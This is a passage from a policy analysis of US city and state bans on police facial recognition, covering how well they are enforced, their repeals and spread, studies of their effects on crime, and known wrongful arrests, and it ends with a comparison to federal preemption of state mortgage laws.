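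The comparison has serious weaknesses, though. San Francisco police were not using facial recognition when the ban passed, according to MIT Technology Review, so the ban probably prevented them from adopting it rather than ending existing use. San Francisco's figure also relies on self-reporting by police and leaves out any results from bulletins. Austin's figure covers only one neighboring department. The Minneapolis baseline may be too low because it counts only searches in the sheriff's system, and campaigners alleged that police there had also used Clearview.

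Low official figures can hide wider police use of facial recognition, and New Orleans is the best example. A federal audit in 2023 counted only 19 facial recognition requests by the city's police, which produced one confirmed match. All of them had gone through a state fusion center, and slow processing and few matches had discouraged officers from using it, according to Biometric Update. The low count partly reflected this poor service, and officers also had a much faster private one, Project NOLA, whose alerts contributed to dozens of arrests over the next two years.

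The bans in San Francisco and Austin probably kept routine searching well below what it would otherwise have been. An officer there who wants a search has to find a willing colleague at another agency and risk leaving an emailed record of an illegal request, instead of sending a form to a unit in the same department. The evidence is moderately good for retrospective searches through other agencies. It is much weaker for private networks, because officers in New Orleans faced no comparable obstacle once they had the app.

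A ban can be worthwhile even if some searches continue. In the earlier example, refusing the tool at first was worth 6 and using it at once was worth 4. If police still make a fraction *w* of the searches they would have made without a ban, and those searches do as much good and harm as before, the value of refusing falls to 6 − 2*w*. A ban that stops nine in ten searches is then worth 5.8, while one that stops none is worth 4, the same as allowing the tool.

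But hidden searches may be more harmful than open ones. Clearview's chief executive warned customers that sharing results with people untrained in facial recognition could lead to more mistakes. An officer who receives a photo by email may not know how good the original image was, how many other candidates the software returned or whether an examiner checked them. If the officer then leaves the search out of the police report, the defense will not know to ask about it.

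### What makes a ban enforceable

Records or reporting revealed every known violation. San Francisco's annual report disclosed its five requests, and public records laws helped expose the searches in Austin and the later ones in New Orleans. None of the main disclosures came from a resident's lawsuit or a defendant's attempt to exclude evidence. Those remedies may still be useful, but both depend on someone learning about the search first.

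People who sue under San Francisco's ordinance can win only a court order, which does little about a search that has already ended. An officer's request to Daly City in 2021, for example, was over long before the public heard of it. Damages for each illegal search would give people a better reason to sue and the city a reason to supervise its detectives, although taxpayers would pay those damages unless the law made officers personally liable.

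Excluding illegally obtained evidence is meant to deter detectives by making a successful prosecution harder. Maine's 2021 statute makes facial recognition data inadmissible if police obtained it illegally. But police rarely offer a face match in court. They use it to find a suspect, then build the case with a witness, a confession or a search of the suspect's home. A rule that excludes only the match would therefore seldom affect a trial. An effective rule has to cover evidence that the match led to and require prosecutors to disclose the facial recognition search. A city has limited power to write such rules for state courts, but its prosecutors may achieve some of the same effect if they avoid cases built on illegal searches. Boudin said he was wary of bringing cases that might have relied on them.

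Mandatory logs take few resources to keep, and San Francisco's worked to the extent that the public learned of the five requests. But Brian Hofer, who directs Secure Justice, said the police had repeatedly violated the ban and needed stronger consequences. A log can also fail completely, as in New Orleans. Officers there received Project NOLA's alerts on their own phones, and if sending Project NOLA a photo does not count as a "use", there is nothing to record.

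The law can close that gap by defining use to include asking for, receiving or acting on a result. It could also require every police report to state how officers first identified the suspect. An officer could still lie, but would then be falsifying a report rather than staying silent.

Audits that look only at official requests have a similar limitation, as the 2023 figures from New Orleans suggest. A better audit would compare the department's log with evidence the department does not control, such as neighboring agencies' search histories, a vendor's account records and officers' emails, like Leander's with Austin detectives. San Francisco could inspect its own department's messages to Daly City and the fusion center, but it cannot order either to open its files.

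A state could detect searches that police ask another agency to run by requiring every agency that runs a face search to record who asked for it, and letting an auditor check those records against the requesting department's log. Massachusetts already requires police to request searches in writing from one of three agencies, which leaves a record on both sides. If Texas had had such a rule, a search run in Leander for an Austin detective would have created two official records, and Austin could have found it without a newspaper's reporting.

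## Do the bans last, and do they spread?

City bans on facial recognition have mostly survived, and New Orleans seems to be the only city that has repealed one binding its police. State bans have not lasted as well. Lawmakers largely stopped adopting new bans after 2021 and have since mostly set conditions on the technology's use.

### How many there are

Published counts differ in what they cover. The Security Industry Association (SIA), a trade group whose members sell facial recognition, supplied the 2024 figure of 21 cities and counties plus Vermont. Its December 2025 *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* lists 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions. The newer count includes laws that only set conditions on use, so the rise from 21 to 23 local jurisdictions does not mean two more have adopted bans.

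The other main list comes from Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns for bans. Members of the public send in entries and the group confirms them from news reports, according to the economics thesis *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025). The dates are still unreliable. Two tables that Taliaferro took from the list give dates a year apart for the vote in Springfield, Massachusetts.

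At least 22 local governments in 11 states voted to ban police use of facial recognition, counting the places named by EFF, Taliaferro and The Washington Post, plus Alameda, California. San Francisco was the first, in May 2019, and Worcester, Massachusetts, was the last, in December 2021. Eight of the 22 are in Massachusetts.

Some of these bans were weak from the start. The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020) reported that Madison's police could still use the technology in human trafficking cases. The ban in King County, Washington, covers only county agencies, not the Seattle police. Panoptic's *Facial Recognition Laws in the United States*, a survey by an Indian digital rights project, does not class Pittsburgh's ordinance as a ban, because police can use the technology if the council approves.

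New Orleans repealed its ban in 2022. Springfield adopted a moratorium that was to last until 2025, when officials would have to reconsider it, according to Innovation & Tech Today's *13 Cities Where Police Are Banned From Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The other 20 appear to still be in force.

### Two bans that became conditions

Virginia's ban lasted one year. Starting in July 2021, it barred local and campus police from using facial recognition unless the legislature authorized it, while state police kept their access. Lawmakers passed it after police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach used Clearview AI without telling city leaders, according to CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US*.

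In July 2022 a new statute let local police use facial recognition software that scores at least 98 percent in a federal accuracy test and performs about equally well across demographic groups. The statute prohibits real-time surveillance and bars police from relying on a match as probable cause for a warrant. An officer who misuses the technology commits a misdemeanor.

Crime was rising, but lobbying also mattered. Suppliers had little say in the original law, but state senator Scott Surovell told Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, that their lobbyists came prepared the following year. Lashrecse Aird, the former delegate who led the push for the ban, thought the companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans elsewhere. The accuracy test is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because software that scores well in a laboratory can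 still return a stranger's face when a detective gives it a blurred image. *From Ban to Approval*, a law review article on the change, concluded that the new statute did not properly account for the harms of police use, according to Biometric Update's *Studies show US police facial recognition use is advancing*.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 by a vote of 6 to 1. A month earlier, the local newsroom The Lens had revealed that police were getting face searches from the FBI and the state police, after the city had denied for years that it used the technology. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known about the searches either. *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reported that he asked for a delay so the department could write a policy. Some council members answered that the city should ban the technology until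 the policy was written or the software was more reliable. So at least some supporters had a temporary ban in mind.

By May 2022, Ferguson was asking the New Orleans council to lift the ban. Homicide reports over the previous two years were 67 percent higher than in the two years before that. At the hearing in July 2022, a police sergeant said detectives had a picture of a suspected serial rapist but could not run it through facial recognition. They identified him later from DNA, after another abduction and rape. The council voted 4 to 2 for repeal. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) lists the conditions that replaced the ban: supervisors must review each search in advance, officers must document it, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest. These conditions resemble Virginia's, as the association notes.

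Three years later, two council members proposed to go further and authorize live facial recognition, which officers had already been getting from the private network Project NOLA. Their ordinance covered 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. It prohibited using the data for immigration enforcement, but a new Louisiana law made it a crime for local officials to refuse requests from federal immigration agents. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reported that council member JP Morrell planned to vote no for this reason. The sponsors withdrew the proposal, and the 2022 rules stayed in place.

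### Temporary bans and exceptions

California and Baltimore let their bans expire, and neither replaced them with conditions.

California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired on January 1, 2023, because state senators had added an end date to the 2019 bill. An attempt to make the moratorium permanent failed in 2022. Dave reported that the ACLU met resistance from police while smash-and-grab robberies filled the news. In 2023 Phil Ting, the assemblyman behind the moratorium, proposed letting police use facial recognition under certain conditions, while the ACLU backed a rival bill to ban it in body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. Neither proposal had become law by January 2025, when Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, called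 California the one state that had gone backwards.

Baltimore's facial recognition ordinance of August 2021 applied to businesses, residents and most city agencies. It left out the police department, which was formally under state control. Taliaferro nevertheless counts the ordinance as a full ban. Violators risked a fine of up to $1,000 and a year in jail. The ordinance expired at the end of 2022, and the council did not extend it.

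These two cases are a problem for the precautionary argument, which favors a moratorium with a review date over an open-ended ban. A review date helps only if legislators use the time to decide what comes next. In both places they did nothing, and police and businesses regained their earlier freedom. In New Orleans and Virginia, where the bans had no expiry date, anyone who wanted the technology back had to win a vote, and had to accept conditions to win it. A moratorium could get the same result if it specified conditions to apply once it ended.

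Vermont came close to this. Its 2020 law forbids police to use facial recognition without the legislature's express consent, which the legislature has since given for one purpose, investigating the sexual exploitation of children. MultiState's *Vermont AI Policy Overview* (2024) dates this exception to 2021. Clarip's *Vermont Enacts a Moratorium on Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement* explains that police may also use the technology with drones, but only on the specific target of the surveillance. Dave described the 2021 exception as chipping away at the ban, though the 2020 law had allowed the legislature to make such exceptions.

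San Francisco has kept its ban but loosened related rules on police surveillance. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which lets police start using a new surveillance tool and submit a policy for it within a year, instead of waiting for the supervisors' approval. Two months later The Washington Post still described the city's police as banned from using facial recognition.

Rising crime clearly helped the opponents of bans, but it cannot explain which bans were repealed, because homicides rose across the country in 2020 and 2021 and the great majority of city bans survived. Bans may also be harder to keep where police already rely on the technology. This fits New Orleans and Virginia but not Massachusetts, where emails obtained by the ACLU show that officers in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville had requested face searches before the bans. With so few repeals, local politics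 probably matters more than any general rule.

### After 2021

No city passed a facial recognition ban in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Opposition to police surveillance has since revived, but the new local bans reported in 2026 concern license plate readers. In October, De Young's *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras* (2026) reported that Tempe had become the first city in Arizona to prohibit them. New Bedford, Massachusetts, followed in November, when the council overrode the mayor's veto by 8 votes to 3 (Focal News, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*, 2026). Other cities have chosen oversight. Urbana, Illinois, now requires council approval of new police technology, and Anchorage adopted reporting rules for tools such as drones and AI programs.

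The most important pending proposal on facial recognition is a New York City bill that would stop shops, arenas and other businesses open to the public from scanning customers' faces. Its best-known target is Madison Square Garden, which has used the technology to turn away lawyers involved in suits against it. By August 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration and a majority of the council supported the bill, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026).

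A Minnesota state bill introduced in February 2026 would ban all government use. A Hawaii bill to restrict police use failed the same year.

### How the bans spread between cities

The wording of the bans is the best evidence that one city influenced another. San Francisco made it unlawful to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or information obtained from it. Berkeley used the same verbs and added "request". New Orleans added "possess" and "sell". The Minnesota bill, as Townhall quotes it, repeats San Francisco's four verbs in the same order. EFF compared 17 local bans and found that many define the technology as Boston did, in language close to San Francisco's.

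Shared wording is better evidence of how cities wrote their bans than of why they wanted them, because national groups were handing out the text. In July 2019, Fight for the Future (2019) published a map of places using or resisting facial recognition, with a toolkit for activists who wanted a ban in their own city. ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition (or Other Surveillance Technology)* has blanks for the city's name. Its preamble cites the bans in Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco as precedents, so earlier bans were at least useful to the campaign as arguments.

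Cities were also reacting to the same events. Research published in 2018 found much higher error rates for women and darker-skinned people, and the ACLU reported that Amazon's software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with arrest photos. In May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Chris Harris of the Austin Justice Coalition told MacMillan that reforms the community had discussed for years "suddenly became possible". In Minneapolis, a coalition that had been working on surveillance in general decided to focus on banning facial recognition, according to Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?*.

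The murder appears to have changed where local governments passed bans, but not how quickly. Nine of the 22 acted in the year before it and the other 13 in the 19 months after, which is about the same pace. All nine early bans were in California or Massachusetts, while nine of the 13 later ones were the first in their states.

| Period | Local bans on police use | In California or Massachusetts | In other states |
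|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 to May 2020 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| June 2020 to December 2021 | 13 | 4 | 9 |

Plausibly, bans first spread through two states with strong local campaigns, and the protests then carried the idea to cities that might not otherwise have considered it. The data cannot prove this. Scholars who studied how local smoking rules spread could compare hundreds of cities over decades, but the facial recognition bans are only 22 cases in 31 months, with a national campaign and a national crisis in the middle.

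Cities almost certainly adopted bans without first seeing them work elsewhere, so the spread of the bans does not fit Brandeis's idea of laboratories well. Somerville, Massachusetts, voted six weeks after San Francisco, far too soon to learn from the results. San Francisco's police did not give the supervisors their summary of the five improper search requests until 2023, after the wave of bans had ended.

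### From cities to states

State laws have kept spreading since cities stopped passing bans. Laperruque, of the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, counted one state with limits on police use in 2017, a dozen in 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. His total is higher than SIA's 13 partly because it includes New Jersey, where the limit comes from a 2023 appellate ruling, *State v. Arteaga*, that requires police to tell defendants about facial recognition searches.

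Most of these states set conditions. Several combine more than one.

| Condition on police use | States at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Warrant, court order or probable cause | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Serious crimes only | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
| Notice to defendants | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
| Testing or accuracy standards | Colorado, Virginia |
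| No arrest on a match alone | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |

The most common condition, a rule against arresting someone on a match alone, is one of the weakest. It still allows police to treat the match as the main evidence, and to contaminate a witness's memory by putting the matched person in a lineup. Robert Williams's 2024 settlement with Detroit addressed the lineup problem by requiring other evidence first. Indiana's 2026 statute contains a similar rule, so a lawsuit against one city may have influenced a state more directly than any city's ban did.

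Maine is the clearest example of a ban spreading from a city to a state. The ACLU supported the successful campaign for Portland's ban in 2020, and the state passed its own law in 2021. The state law generally prohibits government use of facial recognition, with exceptions that include searches for serious crimes when police have probable cause. The ACLU of Maine contrasted it with Washington's 2020 law, which Microsoft backed and which allows police use under certain conditions. Washington requires agencies to test the software in the setting where they will use it, which is a harder test than Virginia's laboratory score.

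Massachusetts cities banned facial recognition before the state passed its law, but the state did not follow with a ban of its own. In December 2020 the legislature passed a near-total ban on police use as part of a police reform bill. Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign it in that form. The compromise he signed at the end of the month lets police request searches, generally with a court order, and allowed cities to keep their bans. The city bans may have helped bring the issue to the legislature, but they did not give the bill's sponsors enough support to insist on prohibition.

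City bans had little influence on other states' laws. Oregon restricted facial recognition in body cameras in 2017, two years before San Francisco acted, and Montana and Utah had no local bans to copy. Their warrant requirements, adopted in 2023 and 2024, were the first in the country. Laperruque thinks a warrant should be the basic rule everywhere, since a photo of someone committing a crime already provides probable cause, while a photo of a peaceful protester does not. He criticizes Montana for also allowing searches for witnesses, which could let police identify a whole crowd because one person in it committed an assault.

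### Suppliers and Congress

Within a week in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stepped back from selling facial recognition to police. IBM left the general facial recognition business. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until a federal law governed the technology.

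Panoptic links these decisions to public anger over police use of the technology against protesters, and the timing supports that. City bans probably had little influence, because only nine cities had passed one by then, and losing their business would not make a large company abandon the rest of the market. Police still had plenty of suppliers to choose from after the suspensions. Dave reported that Clearview, Idemia and Motorola Solutions were all competing for police contracts in 2022.

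Congress has not passed a ban. Members introduced bills in 2019 and 2020, and they have repeatedly reintroduced the moratorium bill that civil liberties groups supported in 2020. Its sponsors did so on September 25, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

Hills's theory would predict roughly this, since bans on police use give companies little reason to ask for a federal rule. Suppliers can go to the city council or the state legislature to win back a lost customer, as they did in Virginia.

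### The Illinois biometric law

Illinois regulated the companies instead. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get a person's written consent before collecting a face scan, fingerprint or similar data. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. The act does not apply to state and local agencies, or to contractors working for them.

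Illinois users sued Facebook over software that suggested names for the people in their photos. With millions of users in the class, even the lower sum could have meant billions of dollars in damages. Facebook settled for $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement in February 2021. That November the company announced that it would shut down the system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people around the world. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason, since Facebook was also under pressure from regulators and the public. Still, no city ban had produced anything comparable.

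The ACLU sued Clearview under the same act for collecting photos without consent. In a settlement of May 2022, Clearview agreed not to sell its main database to most private companies nationwide, and to stop serving Illinois agencies, including local police, for five years. In 2025 a judge approved a separate class settlement that gave the people affected a claim to 23 percent of the company, worth an estimated $52 million, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment.

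Illinois, with about 4 percent of the country's population, thus changed what two companies offered nationwide. Its law had this effect because it made suppliers liable to each person whose face they scanned, and neither company could easily separate Illinois faces from the rest. Causation is much easier to show here than for the spread of city bans, at least for Clearview, whose obligations come from the settlement of a suit under the Illinois law.

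But the settlement pushed Clearview toward selling to police, which city bans were meant to prevent. Dave noted that new police business had become more important to the company after it gave up most private sales. Its promise not to do business with Illinois police also expires in 2027.

Other states have copied the idea of consent more readily than the right to sue. By August 2025, 23 states had laws restricting the mass collection of biometric data, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025). Most leave enforcement to the attorney general, so a case depends on an official choosing to bring it. Such cases can still be expensive for a company, and Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024. Illinois itself has weakened its law a little. After the state's supreme court ruled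 in 2023 that each scan was a separate violation, businesses warned of ruinous damages, and in August 2024 the legislature limited each person to a single recovery.

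## Did the bans change crime, arrests or mistaken identifications?

Nobody has shown that the bans made cities more or less safe. Cities adopted them without knowing how much facial recognition helped, and RAND's *Practical Approach to Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2025) found that its benefits "have yet to be measured" and weighed against its risks. Police usually defend the technology with examples of cases it helped to solve, and supporters of bans respond with examples of innocent people in jail, but we can't tell from these examples how often either happens.

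### Studies of the bans

At least three studies look at bans directly, and two of them are student theses. Latkowski's Georgetown thesis, *Facing Facts* (2024), examines how bans affect police effectiveness. In an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, Taliaferro collected ban dates and examined whether crime rose after the bans.

Taliaferro mainly used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places that did not adopt a policy from the change over the same period in places that did. The difference measures the policy's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

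He compared the eight Massachusetts cities and towns that passed bans with 285 that did not, using crimes reported to police from 2017 to 2023. The table gives monthly figures per 100,000 residents.

| Crime | State average | Estimated change after a ban | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 27.8 | +4.2 | −0.7 to +9.2 |
| Vehicle theft | 8.0 | −0.4 | −1.4 to +0.5 |
| Robbery | 3.3 | 0.0 | −1.1 to +1.0 |
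| Aggravated assault | 15.8 | −1.1 | −5.1 to +3.0 |
| Simple assault | 37.8 | 0.0 | −5.2 to +5.2 |

Every interval includes zero, here and for the other crimes Taliaferro tested. The increase in property damage comes closest to statistical significance, but he ran twelve tests, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong. The intervals are also wide, so robbery could have fallen by a third or risen by almost a third. He concluded that facial recognition does little "at best" to prevent crime. His estimates don't support a conclusion that strong, and they don't show that bans are harmless either.

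His other tests are less reliable. Using one version of a method designed for policies that start at different times, he estimated that bans cut robbery by 3.29 per 100,000 a month. That is almost the entire state average, so the result is probably noise. He also compared crime in 14 cities across the country just before and just after their bans. Property damage rose in the first three days but fell when he extended the comparison to 30 days. Such short comparisons need exact dates, which his lists of bans do not reliably give, and he included Seattle and Baltimore, where the bans did not cover city police.

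A real effect might not appear in the Massachusetts data for three reasons. Four of the eight places had no recorded use of the state's face search service before their bans, so there may have been little for a ban to stop. Massachusetts then restricted searches by all its police, which narrowed the difference between the two groups. Finally, facial recognition can deter only criminals who know police use it, and Boston had denied using it.

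Kim and Joo's conference paper *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement* (2025) studied clearance rates instead, the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by arresting and charging someone. These rates fell significantly after full bans, by similar amounts across races and genders. Kim and Joo think this challenges assumptions that the technology is biased. But a crime normally counts as cleared even if the charges later fail, so clearance rates cannot show whether police arrested the right people.

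The timing of the bans could bias all these comparisons. Most came after George Floyd's murder in May 2020, during the pandemic. Lockdowns changed where and how people committed crimes, protests took officers away from ordinary work, and some departments lost many staff. Cities that banned facial recognition often had strong protest movements, so these shocks may have affected them more than the places researchers compared them with. Taliaferro checked that crime had followed similar trends in both groups, but his graph stops in June 2019, before the pandemic and the protests.

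Simple before-and-after figures are worse. The two-year rise in homicides that preceded New Orleans's repeal, for example, includes months before its ban took effect.

### Studies of cities that adopted the technology

Criminologist Thaddeus Johnson led two studies comparing cities that use facial recognition with cities that don't. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) covered 1,136 American cities in 2016. The researchers used each city's characteristics to estimate how likely its police were to have the technology, then compared cities that used it with similar cities that didn't. Cities that used it had higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people.

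That result covers a single year, so it cannot show whether the gap widened after police began using the technology. Departments that bought the technology early may already have policed differently in ways the available statistics do not measure.

The second study, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and used a difference-in-differences design. Cities that adopted the technology had lower rates of homicide and felony violence afterwards, and racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes did not widen. The two studies' findings on race can both be true, since the first study was not limited to violent crime.

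This is the best published evidence that facial recognition improves safety, but it has two weaknesses. First, a department that buys facial recognition may also buy cameras or hire analysts, which could account for some of the reduction. Second, the cities that adopted it earliest had the largest reductions, although early software was far less accurate than today's. Johnson and his co-authors suggest that the benefits grow with time. If so, the usual form of this regression can mislead, because it partly compares late adopters with cities where the effect is still growing.

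A student thesis by Gao compared Chicago with Milwaukee and found less vehicle theft after Chicago adopted facial recognition, but no link with homicide, robbery, assault or several other crimes. By contrast, Taliaferro estimated slightly less vehicle theft after a ban.

We could not infer the effects of the bans even from a sound estimate of the effects of adopting facial recognition, because some cities, like San Francisco, passed bans when their police were not using it.

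### What New Orleans got from its searches

New Orleans offers more direct evidence, because the council required police to report their searches after it lifted the ban in 2022. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) found that officers made 15 requests from October 2022 to July 2023, 14 of them to identify Black men or boys. Officers dropped one request after identifying the suspect another way, and the department refused another because its policy did not allow facial recognition in identity fraud cases.

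The other 13 requests led to searches, and five of those returned a possible identification. Two were bad matches. In a third case, a homicide, the matched person had not been in the area and police arrested someone else. The other two cases were still open. Police had not arrested anyone the software matched.

The federal audit, which covered some of the same months, found hardly better results. The city's 19 requests in 2023 produced one useful match.

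These results undercut the claim that New Orleans needed the technology to reduce violent crime. They are weaker evidence against facial recognition in general, because even if one search in ten normally led to an arrest, 13 searches would produce no arrests about a quarter of the time.

Project NOLA's live alerts may have been more productive. The nonprofit claimed at least 34 arrests since 2023, but The Washington Post struggled to verify the number, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The city did not track such arrests, and Project NOLA did not publish a full list of its cases.

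### Could city crime data reveal an effect?

Suppose a city of 500,000 people has Massachusetts's average rates of robbery and aggravated assault, or about 1,150 of these crimes a year. Police solve 45 percent of them, or about 518. The city then bans facial recognition, and every search the ban prevents would have concerned one of these crimes.

The key number is the share of searches that would have solved a case police could not otherwise solve. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2025) recounts that Detroit's police chief thought the system misidentified suspects 96 percent of the time. If he was right, at most 4 percent of searches could have solved such a case. The table uses this as a low estimate, along with 10 percent, which is an assumption.

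| Searches a year without a ban | Share that solve an otherwise unsolved case | Solved cases lost | Fall in clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 (Minneapolis's rate before its ban) | 4% | 2 | 0.2 points |
| 100 (about Detroit's total in 2023) | 10% | 10 | 0.9 points |
| 560 (New York's rate in 2019) | 10% | 56 | 4.9 points |

Random variation alone would typically make the number of solved cases differ by about 24 from one year to the next, so a loss of ten could not be detected in one city. A study of eight cities of this size, with three years of data before and after each ban, would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it, assuming nothing else changed. Of the eight Massachusetts places with bans, only Boston is that large.

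An effect on crime itself would be even harder to detect. If each of the ten missed arrests would have prevented five more robberies or assaults, missing them would raise these crimes by about 4 percent. Taliaferro's interval for robbery extends about a third in each direction, which is too wide to reveal a rise that small.

If several cities had searched at New York's rate before their bans, their combined data would clearly show the loss. But no city with a ban is known to have used facial recognition nearly that much, so it is hard to attribute all of the fall in clearance rates that Kim and Joo found to the bans. Either police had been searching far more than their records show, or much of the fall had other causes, such as the upheaval of 2020. Unrecorded searches are possible, since officers in several cities searched without their leaders' knowledge.

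City data can reveal the effect of a tool that police use constantly, such as license plate readers, which check every passing car. Vehicle theft fell about 11 percent in the year after police installed the readers, relative to comparison agencies, according to an analysis in City Journal. Clearances of vehicle thefts rose about 16 percent. Detectives in most American cities use facial recognition only occasionally, so its effects are much harder to measure.

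### Known wrongful arrests

By June 2026, 15 people were publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match* (2026). Detroit police were responsible for three of the cases, forces in Florida for three and forces in Maryland for two. The other seven began with police in Arizona, Louisiana, Missouri, Nevada, New Jersey, New York and North Dakota. Most of the people were Black, and misleading photo lineups contributed to at least seven of the arrests, according to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology* (2026).

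An arrest in Florence, Kentucky, appears to be a sixteenth case. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He alleges that the detective relied only on a face recognition match, against department policy. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

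Other published counts are lower. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) cites The Washington Post's January 2025 count of at least eight, and FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (March 2026) gives at least nine.

The rising count does not prove that the technology is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents depends on how often people report them, how widely people use the technology, and how often each use causes harm. Cases can also become public years later. Police detained Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021 for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail. The ACLU added her to its list only in April 2026. The true number of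 wrongful arrests is almost certainly higher than 16, because police often do not disclose a facial recognition search and an innocent person may never learn of it.

None of the police forces behind these 16 known cases was under a ban on using facial recognition. This is weak evidence for bans, because the cities that adopted them have only about 2 percent of the country's population. If police in those cities had used the technology as police elsewhere did, we would expect about 0.3 of the cases to have happened there, and the chance of seeing none would be about 72 percent.

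A ban on police use might also have failed to prevent some of these arrests. In Williams's case, a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran the facial recognition search. The bank investigator told one county's police about the software but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Officers in those two counties could have broken a ban like San Francisco's without knowing it.

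*Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR match* (Burt, 2026) reports that a casino's false match led police in Reno, Nevada, to arrest Jason Killinger. The wording of San Francisco's ban would forbid police to act on the casino's result, but some other cities let police accept results from businesses.

### Solved cases against wrongful arrests

A ban that police obey will almost certainly leave some crimes unsolved, since even Austin's few illegal searches led to charges in at least one case. It also removes one cause of mistaken arrests. Which effect is larger depends heavily on how carefully a department would otherwise use the technology.

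Detroit's three known wrongful arrests happened between July 2019 and February 2023. If its police made about 100 searches in each of those four years, there was one known wrongful arrest for every 133 searches. At the assumed success rate of 10 percent, a ban would have left about 13 cases unsolved for each wrongful arrest it prevented, a trade many people would accept. The ACLU's list includes one wrongful arrest in New York. The same calculation there gives nearly a thousand unsolved cases for each wrongful arrest prevented, even if we count only the 9,850 requests from 2019. Any undiscovered wrongful arrests would lower both figures.

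Detroit has since reduced its risk without a ban. Lawsuits, especially the 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, brought stricter rules. Detroit police made only nine searches in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Per resident, that is about as few as Austin was known to make under its ban. Nearly all nine concerned murders, aggravated assaults or robberies, so Detroit can still use the software in its worst cases but gets little help from it in others.

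## Other fields: what followed when higher law displaced local law

Researchers cannot tell from crime data what the facial recognition bans achieved, but other fields have longer records of what happens when a higher government removes a local rule. The best evidence comes from mortgage lending. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted some lenders from state law while their competitors still had to obey it, so researchers could compare the two groups.

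### Mortgages: the exemption for national banks

State laws against predatory lending tried to stop loans that exploit the borrower, such as those with a large penalty for early repayment or those too big for a family to repay. Congress had restricted the most expensive mortgages in 1994, but its thresholds were so high that the restrictions reached only about 1 percent of subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit. North Carolina passed a stricter law in 1999. By the end of 2007, thirty states and the District of Columbia had some kind of subprime statute, according to *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*, by White, Reid and colleagues.

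*Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012) recounts how lenders organized against these laws because they feared liability. Hills would have expected them to turn to Congress, but they got relief from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national (federally chartered) banks. In January 2004 the OCC overrode state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" those banks' lending, and extended the exemption to their operating subsidiaries. Independent mortgage companies still had to follow state law.

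The OCC's reasons, collected in its *Special Interest—On Preemption and Visitorial Powers* (2004), closely resemble the current case against state AI laws. The agency argued that credit markets were national, and that a growing number of state and local rules raised costs that banks would pass on to customers or avoid by dropping products. It also saw little sign of abuse by national banks. It replaced the state laws with two general standards. Banks could not make consumer loans based mainly on what they would recover by foreclosing, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, and they could not engage in practices that were unfair or deceptive under existing federal law. Neither standard specifically limited early-payment penalties or loans on which the debt grows over time.

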